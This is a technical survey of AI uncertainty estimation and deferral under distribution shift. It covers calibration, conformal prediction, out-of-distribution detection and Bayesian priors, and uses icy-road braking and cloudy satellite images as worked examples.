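# Structural domain knowledge and reliable AI uncertainty under distribution shift

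## What must an uncertainty estimate get right before a machine can defer on it?

Deferral means handing a decision to a human, a slower solver or a safe fallback instead of acting on a model's output. Cars, robots, diagnostic tools and software agents can all handle the cases they will probably get right and defer on the rest. To separate the two, the machine needs an uncertainty estimate, a number for how likely an output is to be wrong or how far off it might be. Models usually learn that number from data, so it can be unreliable on the same inputs as the outputs themselves. This danger is greatest under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. One proposed remedy is structural knowledge, which means facts about a domain that people have before they see any data, such as a symmetry, a conservation law or a governing equation.

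Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, trained steering-and-throttle controllers by trial and error and tested them on a 2.8 km race circuit in a detailed driving simulator. One controller had trained in a physics-based model of a car, with equations for the tyres and drivetrain, that the team had fitted only to dry asphalt. On dry asphalt, it finished the lap with the smoothest steering of any controller they compared. When they added seven patches of ice to the track, it covered about 30% of the lap, on average over ten runs, before spinning out. Two other controllers trained only on asphalt covered 19% and 40%, and versions of those two that had trained on ice covered 59% and 83%.

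None of these controllers could hand over control. Permanent caution would have been a poor substitute. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety limits strict enough for ice severely restrict a car on dry asphalt, while limits tuned for asphalt are unsafe on ice. The car has to tell the two situations apart, preferably before it reaches the ice.

### The price of handing over

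Suppose a wrong action costs $L$, a handover costs $c$, and the action on offer has probability $p$ of being wrong. Acting then costs $pL$ on average, and handing over costs $c$ whatever happens. So the machine should hand over when

$$pL > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > c/L.$$

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100 and handing over causes a loss of 5. The machine should then hand over when the chance of error exceeds 5%. If a model estimates that chance at 2% when it is really 20%, the machine acts because its expected loss appears to be only 2. Its true expected loss is 20, compared with 5 for handing over.

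Underconfidence, the opposite mistake, does less damage. A model that reports 20% when the true probability is 2% triggers a handover, with a loss of 5, when acting would have had an expected loss of 2. With these values, an overconfident report can increase the expected loss by as much as 95 and an underconfident one by at most 5, though the smaller losses accumulate in a car that raises the alarm every few minutes.

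C. K. Chow worked out the rule for classifiers in 1970, with the loss from an error set at 1. Under this rule, the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where once the probability of the top label is above 80%, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%. Even getting the correct side of the threshold is difficult for a deep neural network, because its probabilities are hard to estimate well, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes.

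Both $c$ and $L$ are simplifications. The human who takes over can also be wrong, and *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes methods that treat the human as a second predictor with its own loss function; $c$ then includes the human's mistakes as well as the penalty for asking. The loss $L$ also varies. In *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (Ward, Etter and colleagues, 2025), a small wheeled robot drove around cardboard boxes at an ice rink, with turf laid over part of the ice. A learned motion model that stayed fixed predicted the robot's movements less accurately than one that kept updating, but the planner kept control despite the errors. The robot was slow, and the same errors would probably lead to a different loss at motorway speed.

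### Calibration, ranking and coverage

People praise an uncertainty estimate for several different properties, and it is easy to demonstrate one of them and then rely on another.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases with a reported risk of 20%, about 20% should go wrong. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort $N$ predictions into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group $b$, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size $n_b$:

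$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the answer depends somewhat on how one defines the groups, and that small test sets make it unstable.

Ranking well requires only that riskier cases get higher scores. A model that always reports a tenth of the true risk ranks cases perfectly, but a machine that defers only when the reported risk exceeds 5% would act on cases with a true risk of up to 50%. Ranking is enough for an operator who sends a fixed share of cases to a person, such as the riskiest 3%, or who has labelled cases from current conditions and can use them to set the threshold. After a shift, those labelled cases are usually missing. *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence* (2024)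 describes a driving simulator in which manual control takes over when the relative spread of the steering network's predictions stays past a set limit for 50 steps of two milliseconds each. This spread is not a probability of leaving the road, so the cost rule can't be applied to it until someone checks how often the car errs at each level of spread.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval or set. (Research on abstaining classifiers, including Ruggieri and Pugnana's survey, also uses "coverage" for the share of cases the machine handles without deferring.) Coverage is an average over all cases, so if one day in twenty is icy, an interval for braking distance can miss on every icy day, hit on all the others, and still have 95% coverage.

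A fixed threshold needs stricter calibration than ECE measures. Suppose 1,000 cases all have a reported risk of 2%, but the true risk is 2% in 950 of them and 20% in the other 50, which are icy. The overall error rate is then 2.9%, so the ECE is 0.9 percentage points, which would look excellent in a results table. Raising every reported risk to 2.9% would reduce the ECE to zero, but the machine would still act on all 50 icy cases. Each would add 15 to the expected loss compared with a handover, or 750 in total. The reported risks must therefore match the error frequencies on ice as well as over the whole year, which also requires the estimate to rank cases well enough to put the icy ones above the threshold.

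### What changes in a shift

Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the data changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcomes stays the same, as when a self-driving car trained in town drives on a motorway. Under label shift, some outcomes become more or less common, but each outcome still looks the same in the data. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, in which a patient with given symptoms becomes more likely to have the disease. Under concept shift, the same input comes to indicate a different outcome. For example, certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that indicated bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might be labelled COVID-19 afterwards.

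The kind of shift that ice causes depends on the model's inputs. If the inputs are speed, rate of turn and steering command, ice causes a concept shift, because the same inputs produce different motion. If the inputs also include a surface label, as in some of Gu and colleagues' models, ice is an input value that a model trained only on asphalt has never met. That input is out of distribution, meaning outside the training range, so a detector can flag it.

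A machine can have two different grounds for refusing a case, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right answer even with plenty of similar training examples, either because the outcome is partly random given the inputs or because the model is too simple for the true relationship. A case is novel when it is too unlike anything in the training set. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. A low probability for the top label is a reasonable sign of ambiguity but a poor sign of novelty, since a classifier can assign 99% to an input that is far from all its training data and deep on one side of a boundary. Detecting novelty requires a measure of distance or density instead. Neither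 kind of measure would detect the first metre of black ice if the camera image and the speed are the same as on a dry road.

### What more data can and cannot remove

Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome, as when two identical stops on the same road end half a metre apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how slippery the next road is, and more data could reduce it. The border between the two depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that a richer model may be able to explain what another model treats as noise. For example, if a model has no input for the road surface, it treats the difference between asphalt and ice as noise in the braking distance.

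More data reduces uncertainty about a case only if the data are informative about that case. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small construction. A single hidden fair coin determines every label in region 1, while the labels in region 0 are separate, independent coin flips. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1. The uncertainty is one bit, and none of it is noise, because anyone who knew the hidden coin could predict the label perfectly. A million more cases from region 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single case from region 1 would remove it. In a noisier version, where a small fraction $\eta$ of the data comes from region 1, the uncertainty falls only after roughly $1/\eta$ cases. If one training case in 100,000 involves ice, a fleet needs on the order of 100,000 cases before the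 data help much.

Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models separately, as an ensemble, and measuring how much their predictions disagree. If five networks predict braking distances from 14 to 50 metres for the same stop, the spread indicates high uncertainty. Young's proofs give a reason not to rely on this measure too heavily. In one idealised training regime, every model converges on the same prediction, so the disagreement goes to zero while the true uncertainty does not change. In another, where each network fits a single dataset exactly, the disagreement comes from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a setting the engineer chose. Real ensembles need not match either case, and Roschewitz and colleagues found them among the most effective ways to improve calibration on shifted images. But models with the same gap in their training data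 can still agree on predictions for cases in that gap.

Another approach is to assign probabilities directly to the possible explanations. A prior is the set of probabilities before seeing data, and a posterior is the set after. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) does this for the friction coefficient of a simulated road, which measures how much grip the tyres have. A person included icy values in the prior, so the controller allows for ice from the start, without any icy data. On a road with a true coefficient of 0.7, the posterior moves gradually towards higher grip as the car drives. A version that never updated its prior also stayed in its lane in all 30 test runs, on dry, wet and icy roads.

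### A guarantee that does not need a correct model

Conformal prediction seems to avoid these problems. It sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out cases, and it has a proof of coverage. The most common version is split conformal prediction.

1. Split the labelled data at random into two parts, and fit the model $f$ on one of them.
2. On each of the $n$ cases in the other part, the calibration set, compute a score for how wrong the model was, such as the absolute error $|y - f(x)|$.
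3. Choose a tolerable miss rate $\alpha$. Put the scores in order and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new input $x$, output the interval $f(x) \pm \hat q$.

With 99 calibration stops and a miss rate of 5%, $\hat q$ is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, every predicted braking distance gets a margin of 1.2 metres either way, and the true distance falls within that margin with probability at least 95%.

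The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probabilities. If there are no ties, the new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) builds its general theory on this fact. The proof doesn't depend on the model's quality, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) also notes, though a bad model gets a wide interval.

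The coverage guarantee therefore depends on exchangeability, which a distribution shift breaks. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car on a road with friction coefficient 0.8 needs about 14 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. With a coefficient of 0.2, it needs about 57. If every calibration stop was on dry asphalt, the error on ice is about 43 metres, which is always the largest of the 100 errors. Coverage on ice is zero, yet the stated margin is still 1.2 metres. Some versions of the theorem apply to data that are not exchangeable. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) replaces the guaranteed coverage of $1-\alpha$ with $1-\alpha-\eta$, where $\eta$ (unrelated to Young's fraction) is a slack term. This helps if someone can show that the slack is small, but 99 stops on dry asphalt cannot show that for ice.

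### Knowledge that holds in every region

Those braking distances come from the formula $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. To a first approximation, the formula works as well on ice as on asphalt, and only $\mu$ changes.

Other structural facts apply just as widely. A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged. On a level road, for example, a car's braking distance is the same whether it faces north or east. A function is equivariant if its output transforms in a matching way, so that turning the car by 90 degrees on the map also turns its predicted path by 90 degrees. Gu and colleagues built in this equivariance by describing motion relative to the car's own body instead of the map. A conservation law keeps some total constant. For example, a car sliding over level, frictionless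 ice with no other force on it keeps its momentum.

Facts like these could help with deferral because they connect regions. In Young's construction, data from region 0 are useless for region 1 only because nothing relates the two regions, and a law would relate them. A symmetry can also help distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. For example, a compass heading that never occurred in training doesn't affect the stopping distance, while a new level of grip changes it a great deal.

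The controller that spun out after 30% of the lap did so even though it had learned from a model that included physics. The braking formula suggests how that can happen. If the friction coefficient $\mu$ can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, the formula gives braking distances of 13 to 57 metres at 15 metres per second, a range wide enough to make a car slow down or hand over control. If $\mu$ is fixed at 0.8 based on dry-road data, the same formula gives 14 metres and no warning. In this small case, knowledge that holds everywhere can provide reliability that data from one region cannot, provided that whoever writes down the law also keeps a wide enough range for $\mu$, which the law does not determine.

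## How well does uncertainty survive a change of data?

Building structural knowledge into a model takes effort, so it is worthwhile only if it works better than generic methods, which use only training data and general statistical techniques. Researchers have measured how well those generic methods hold up under shift.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, photographs, newsgroup posts and records of clicks on adverts, then tested them on increasingly altered data. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In the advert records, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones. Ideally, confidence would have fallen as much as accuracy did.

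One of the methods they tested, temperature scaling, is the standard way to correct a classifier's confidence after training. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The engineer picks the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit the labels of held-out familiar cases. A value above 1 lowers confidence but leaves the top class unchanged. For example, if the scores of two classes differ by 4, the top class gets a probability of 98% at $T = 1$ and 88% at $T = 2$.

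Another method, dropout, switches off random parts of the network on each of many passes and averages the predictions. The ensembles averaged the predictions of ten networks with different random starting weights. For each method, the table shows the ECE that the worst quarter of the shifted test sets reached or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet (larger photographs) | Advert clicks |
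|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Ensembles did best on photographs, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network gave no benefit, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. But on the advert data, the ensemble had a slightly higher ECE than the plain network, and temperature scaling did worse than no correction.

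Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were correct. An ensemble that deferred only when its confidence was below 90% would have been wrong in more than a third of the cases it decided itself.

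*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that in current-generation vision models, expected calibration error falls as distortion grows, even though accuracy also falls. A model that starts out underconfident can produce the same pattern with fixed confidence, so the result doesn't show that confidence responds to the shift. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on average and is right on 85% of clean images. If distortion cuts its accuracy to 70% and its confidence doesn't change, the average gap shrinks from 15 points to zero. If accuracy falls to 50%, the gap grows to 20 points, and the model is now overconfident, which is more dangerous.

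### Other scanners, hospitals and places

Artificial distortions are easy to produce, but results on them don't always hold for the shifts that occur in practice. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight image-classification tasks with realistic shifts. In one task, models trained to assess breast density on images from one type of mammography scanner were tested on images from five others. In another, models graded diabetic eye disease in photographs from the US, India and France, taken with equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to phone cameras. The other six tasks covered chest X-rays from a different source, tissue slides from two new hospitals, wildlife camera images from new places, unfamiliar subpopulations of known classes (two tasks), and sketches and clip art instead of photographs.

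Models fine-tuned from foundation models, which are networks already trained on broad collections of images, were much better calibrated than models trained from random weights, on both shifted and familiar data. Size does not explain this, since larger models tended to be worse calibrated among those trained from scratch, and a network of the same design did better with pretraining than without it. Averaging three models improved calibration further, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall.

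Changing the training objective also helped in some cases. Label smoothing trains the network on slightly softened labels, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident predictions. Together they cut ECE under shift by 50% on the two subpopulation tasks, compared with ordinary training. Without any later correction, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks. After a correction such as temperature scaling, however, no training objective consistently beat the ordinary one.

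For single models, the most effective correction used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the held-out data, about one for every ten familiar images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. They then fitted the temperature as usual. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, which included mammograms and animal photographs. A more elaborate method designed for shifted data did no better than plain temperature scaling with the same textures. Among the fine-tuned foundation models, the simpler method gave the best balance between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data in six of the eight tasks.

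The labels on the textures suggest why the method works. A confident prediction on a texture counts as an error, so fitting produces a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. This helps under shift, where models are usually overconfident, but it can lower confidence too much on familiar images. On five of the tasks, the team found a trade-off between calibration under shift and calibration on familiar data. When confidence on familiar data is too low, a system that defers when unsure hands over more cases than necessary.

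In ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse. Averaging several models already lowers confidence, so using the textures to lower it again probably lowers it too much. The team got the best results under shift by calibrating each member on ordinary held-out data and then averaging. Calibrating after averaging worked better on familiar data.

A correction that varies from image to image could in principle avoid this trade-off. Roschewitz and colleagues tested one that adjusts the temperature according to how far an image is from its nearest neighbours among known examples, measured in the network's representation space. It substantially improved results on mammograms, worsened some results on tissue slides, and changed little on several other tasks.

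### Recalibration under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied a harsher case, satellite and aerial images under synthetic cloud. They trained a simple classifier on each of 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and left the encoders unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the middle of five cloud strengths. The average expected calibration error (ECE) there was about 0.35, mostly from overconfidence, so the models reported roughly 70% confidence but were right about a third of the time.

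Temperature scaling, with $T$ fitted on 400 clean images for each dataset, barely changed this. Under the same cloud, the average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

Among familiar cases with the same confidence score $s$, the model gets some share $a(s)$ right. Recalibration replaces $s$ with an estimate of $a(s)$. Under cloud, the share changes to some other value $a'(s)$, which can't be estimated from the clean images alone. Thin haze and heavy cloud need different corrections, but the 400 clean images are the same in both cases. Any procedure that uses only those images will therefore give the same correction for both, which can't be right for both. A more flexible formula than temperature scaling would have the same problem.

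A temperature correction can fail even under a pure covariate shift, where the correct label for each image does not change. Many different images share the same score, and cloud changes which images those are. Suppose the model is right on 88% of clean images with a score difference of 4, so that $T = 2$ is correct for them. If it is right on only 40% of cloudy images with the same score difference, it still assigns them 88% confidence. The correction carries over only if the share of correct answers at each score stays the same, for example when hard cases become more common but the scores still identify them as hard equally well.

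Averaging an ensemble of five classifiers lowered ECE slightly under the middle cloud strength for 11 of the 15 encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested this way, but large errors remained. All five classifiers shared one frozen encoder, so this was a weaker test of ensembling than averaging whole networks. If the encoder represents a cloudy town much like a clear snowfield, all five classifiers will tend to make the same mistake.

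The team also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole functions instead of fitting a single one. Under heavy cloud, this roughly halved the signed error (average confidence minus average accuracy), while accuracy stayed similar. But on clean images it tripled ECE, from about 0.036 to 0.108, so some of the improvement may come from lower confidence on all images, as with the textures. Ovadia and colleagues had also tried a Gaussian process as the last layer on CIFAR-10, and it did no better than the other methods that changed only that layer.

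On average, encoders pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident than those pretrained on everyday photographs, with a higher average ECE for every type and strength of corruption. Lehmann and colleagues found a possible reason. Corruption changed the satellite encoders' output less, although the output lost just as much information about the label, so the classifier on top had little basis for lowering its confidence. The evidence is a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had similarly stable output yet was the least overconfident of all. Still, it suggests a risk for structural knowledge too. Making a model insensitive to a change is useful only if the change is harmless. Otherwise, it can remove the model's basis for lowering its confidence when its predictions get worse.

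Confidence also became worse at ranking cases. As the cloud thickened, deferring the least confident 10% of images raised accuracy on the rest by smaller amounts, and for some models it didn't raise accuracy at all. Part of that decline follows from the lower overall accuracy, because at 34% even a perfect ranking would raise accuracy on the remaining 90% to only 38%. A measure that covers all possible deferral rates and equals zero for a perfect ranking gives stronger evidence. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle cloud strength and 0.201 at the highest.

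A buyer could not have used results on clean images to pick the encoder that was best calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE under the middle cloud strength was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Intervening during training can improve calibration more than correcting it afterwards. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that networks are often best calibrated early in training, then become overconfident while gaining little accuracy. Its method saves the early network and penalises later versions if their predictions drift too far from the early network's. The paper tested this by fine-tuning the language model Llama3-8B on easy science questions and then asking it commonsense questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) on the commonsense questions was 25.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 12.5%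 with the new method. That was still about seven times the new method's ECE on the familiar science questions, which was 1.7%.

### When can a detector learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect in practice, which makes it difficult for a model to defer on them when its confidence can't be trusted after a shift. Xie and colleagues trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, the network with ordinary training also accepted 61% of the unfamiliar ones. The new training method reduced that only to 60%.

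Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when such detection is possible in principle. In their setting, the training data contain only known classes, but in use a share $\alpha$ of the inputs belongs to unknown classes. The classifier must name the right known class or answer "unknown". They call the task learnable if, as the training data grow, some algorithm's loss approaches the lowest its family of classifiers can achieve, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration. Whether the task is learnable depends on which combinations are considered.

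If every combination is possible, no algorithm succeeds, except with a trivial family of classifiers. The proof rests on a condition that any learnable case must meet. Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the loss of classifier $h$ on known classes and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its loss on unknown ones. Then for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1,

$$\inf_h \bigl[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\bigr] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

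where $\inf$ stands for the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. In other words, a single classifier must do essentially as well on both kinds of data as the best specialist does on each. Overlap between the two kinds can make this impossible. If some unknown inputs look exactly like known ones, accepting them misses the unknown cases and flagging them rejects the known ones. The better choice depends on $\alpha$, about which the training data contain no information.

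Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection can fail for a family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, meaning that the family can label only a limited number of points in every possible way. The result assumes that, for each input, some classifier in the family could flag it, and that a classifier may accept any number of inputs. Roughly, unknown inputs might lie in any gap between the known ones, and a family of limited flexibility cannot exclude every gap.

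Ordinary neural networks have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Learnability also only describes what happens as the data grow without limit.

Detection becomes possible when the range of unknown data is suitably restricted. If the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many candidates for the distribution of known data, detection is learnable exactly when Fang and colleagues' compatibility condition holds. This requires that, for each candidate, one classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss on the known data and, at the same time, on every kind of unknown data that might accompany it. They argue that this is realistic when the unknown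 images clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style, and that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

These theorems concern new classes, so they do not directly cover a known class seen through cloud, where the old label is still correct. But the difficulty is similar, because familiar data cannot determine at what point the machine should start to defer if any kind of input might arrive.

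### What is left for structural knowledge to supply

Someone therefore has to specify which changes are possible, and a physical law is one way to do that. The braking formula, for example, reduces an unlimited variety of unfamiliar roads to one unknown number, the friction coefficient. But the law has to cover the shift that occurs, and a friction formula doesn't account for a failed brake.

Structural knowledge could also make a model's uncertainty respond more selectively to changes in the data. A higher scaling temperature lowers confidence on both clear and cloudy days, and a distance measure can increase as much for harmless changes as for dangerous ones. A symmetry built into the model would determine which changes it ignores.

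Any model that uses structural domain knowledge should be compared with a strong baseline. In 2019, an ensemble with no knowledge of the domain reached an ECE of 0.110 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.288 for a plain network. A new method that halved the plain network's ECE to 0.144 would still do worse than that ensemble.

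## Why does the prior decide what a model believes away from its data?

In Bayesian statistics, an engineer can encode structural knowledge in a model's prior. Plentiful training data usually outweigh the prior nearby, but far from the data, the prior can determine both the prediction and the model's confidence in it.

Suppose the model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the observed outputs also contain noise with variance 1. Each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. All 100 training points have $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. For example, $x_2$ might measure the amount of ice on a road, and every training drive might have been on an ice-free road.

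Each of these points adds $x_1^2 = 1$ to the precision of $w_1$ (the inverse of its variance) and $x_2^2 = 0$ to the precision of $w_2$. The precision of $w_1$ therefore rises from 1 to 101, while that of $w_2$ stays at 1. The posterior variance of the mean prediction, which leaves out the noise, is

$$\frac{x_1^2}{101} + x_2^2.$$

This is about 0.0099 on a dry road, at (1, 0), and about 9.01 at (1, 3), where the 9 comes entirely from the prior on $w_2$. A million dry drives would shrink the first term almost to zero but leave the 9 unchanged.

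Suppose the engineer encodes the assumption that the output does not depend on $x_2$ by fixing $w_2$ at zero. The variance at (1, 3) falls to 0.0099, the same as on a dry road. If the assumption is true, the model can predict accurately in a region where it has no data. If the true value of $w_2$ is 1, the prediction is off by about 3, which is 30 posterior standard deviations of the mean. After a million dry drives, the same error would be 3,000 standard deviations. The training data are identical with and without the assumption, so the extra confidence at (1, 3) comes from the assumption.

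The assumption also makes the model slow to correct the error. Suppose one observation at (1, 3) is 3 above the prediction. The model raises its prediction there by 2.7 if $w_2$ is free, but by only 0.03 if $w_2$ is fixed, because it treats the rest of the gap as noise. Even with a softer assumption that gives $w_2$ a prior variance of 0.01 instead of zero, an error of 3 is still more than nine standard deviations.

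### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts the prior on functions directly, without any weights. For any finite set of inputs, it gives the outputs a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, $k(x, x')$, sets the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is the RBF (radial basis function) kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

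Under this prior, inputs much closer together than the length scale $\ell$ have similar outputs, and inputs many length scales apart have almost unrelated ones. After some noisy observations, the variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

$$k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_*.$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_*$ contains the covariances between the new input and each training input, $K$ contains the covariances among the training inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Far from all the data, the entries of $\mathbf{k}_*$ are close to zero, so the variance and the mean prediction return to their prior values. The prior mean is usually zero.

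With 100 observations at a single input, a noise variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, the variance at that input is 0.0099, as in the regression. It rises to 0.64 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at a distance of 2 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3. A machine needs this increase in variance if it is to defer on unfamiliar inputs, but the increase depends on the length scale. With a length scale of 10, the variance at a distance of 3 is only 0.095. Because all the observations are at one input, they contain no information about which length scale is right.

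### Dead pixels

A Bayesian neural network has a prior on every weight and averages its predictions over the posterior. Many researchers expected such networks to cope well with shifted data. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why they often do worse than ordinary networks on such data. In one experiment, a Bayesian network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs was about 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on clean images. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

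A crude approximation of the posterior is an unlikely cause. The experimenters used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approximates the posterior closely but requires a lot of computation. A single sample for a network of this kind took an hour on a cluster of 512 specialised chips, according to *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (Wang and Aitchison, 2022).

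Izmailov and colleagues start with pictures of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black and so have the value zero. The network multiplies each corner pixel by a weight, but the product is zero in every training example, so the weight does not affect how well the network fits the data. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, as with $w_2$ in the regression. When noise later brightens the corner, the Bayesian network multiplies the pixel by random draws from the prior. An ordinary network uses only the most probable weights. Under a normal prior with mean zero, the most probable value of this weight is zero, so the corner pixel does not affect the ordinary network's output.

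The same result holds for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant across the training data, such as the difference between two pixels that always match. To test this, the team added noise to the digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The ordinary network remained accurate, but the Bayesian one did not. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

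In the linear regression, a $w_2$ that the data don't constrain widens the uncertainty without moving the mean prediction, because positive and negative values cancel. They don't cancel in the many neural networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If $w_2$ has a standard normal distribution and $x_2 = 3$, the average of $w_2x_2$ is zero, but after ReLU it is about 1.2. Later layers then receive values unlike any in training, and accuracy falls.

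Lower accuracy would matter less for deferral if confidence fell with it. Izmailov and colleagues found that, on average, their Bayesian networks were better calibrated than a single ordinary network, but under heavy corruption they were much worse calibrated than an ensemble of ten. At the highest level of pixelation, even the single network was better calibrated than they were.

These results help explain why ensembles do well on distorted photographs. Each member is an ordinary network that has learned to ignore the unused directions. Ignoring them would be dangerous on the icy road. If training penalises large weights, it builds in an assumption that nobody deliberately made: $w_2$ is zero in every member, so the members agree as closely at (1, 3) as on a dry road.

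### A prior that ignores unused directions

As a partial repair, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior called EmpCov, for "empirical covariance". It gives the first-layer weights a normal prior with covariance

$$\alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the training inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\varepsilon$, so the weights stay near zero.

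EmpCov raised the accuracy of a convolutional Bayesian network on digits with Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10, Bayesian networks consistently matched ensembles on calibration only with the EmpCov prior. EmpCov gave no significant improvement on digits with added brightness or fog, which shift the average pixel value, and the team designed a separate prior for those. It also failed to help when ten pixels revealed the label in training but not in testing. A fully connected network scored 87.0% with EmpCov and 90.8% with the standard prior. The misleading pixels varied widely in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights.

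If the inputs in the two-feature example are not centred, EmpCov almost fixes $w_2$ at zero. That is sensible for a corner pixel but dangerous for ice, and the training inputs look the same in both cases. Wang and Aitchison point out that the older Zellner g-prior instead uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so it allows larger weights in directions where the inputs vary little. They suspect that EmpCov suits images, where such directions are probably uninformative, and that the g-prior suits problems whose informative inputs have very different scales. An engineer therefore needs some domain knowledge to choose between them.

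Wang and Aitchison's own method, ShiftMatch, keeps the prior unchanged and transforms the network's internal values on a batch of test images so that their means and spatial correlations match those from training. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised the Bayesian network's accuracy by 24.6 percentage points and an ensemble's by 12.4, after which the two performed about equally well. But ShiftMatch needs a batch of similarly corrupted inputs, which a car does not have when it first reaches ice.

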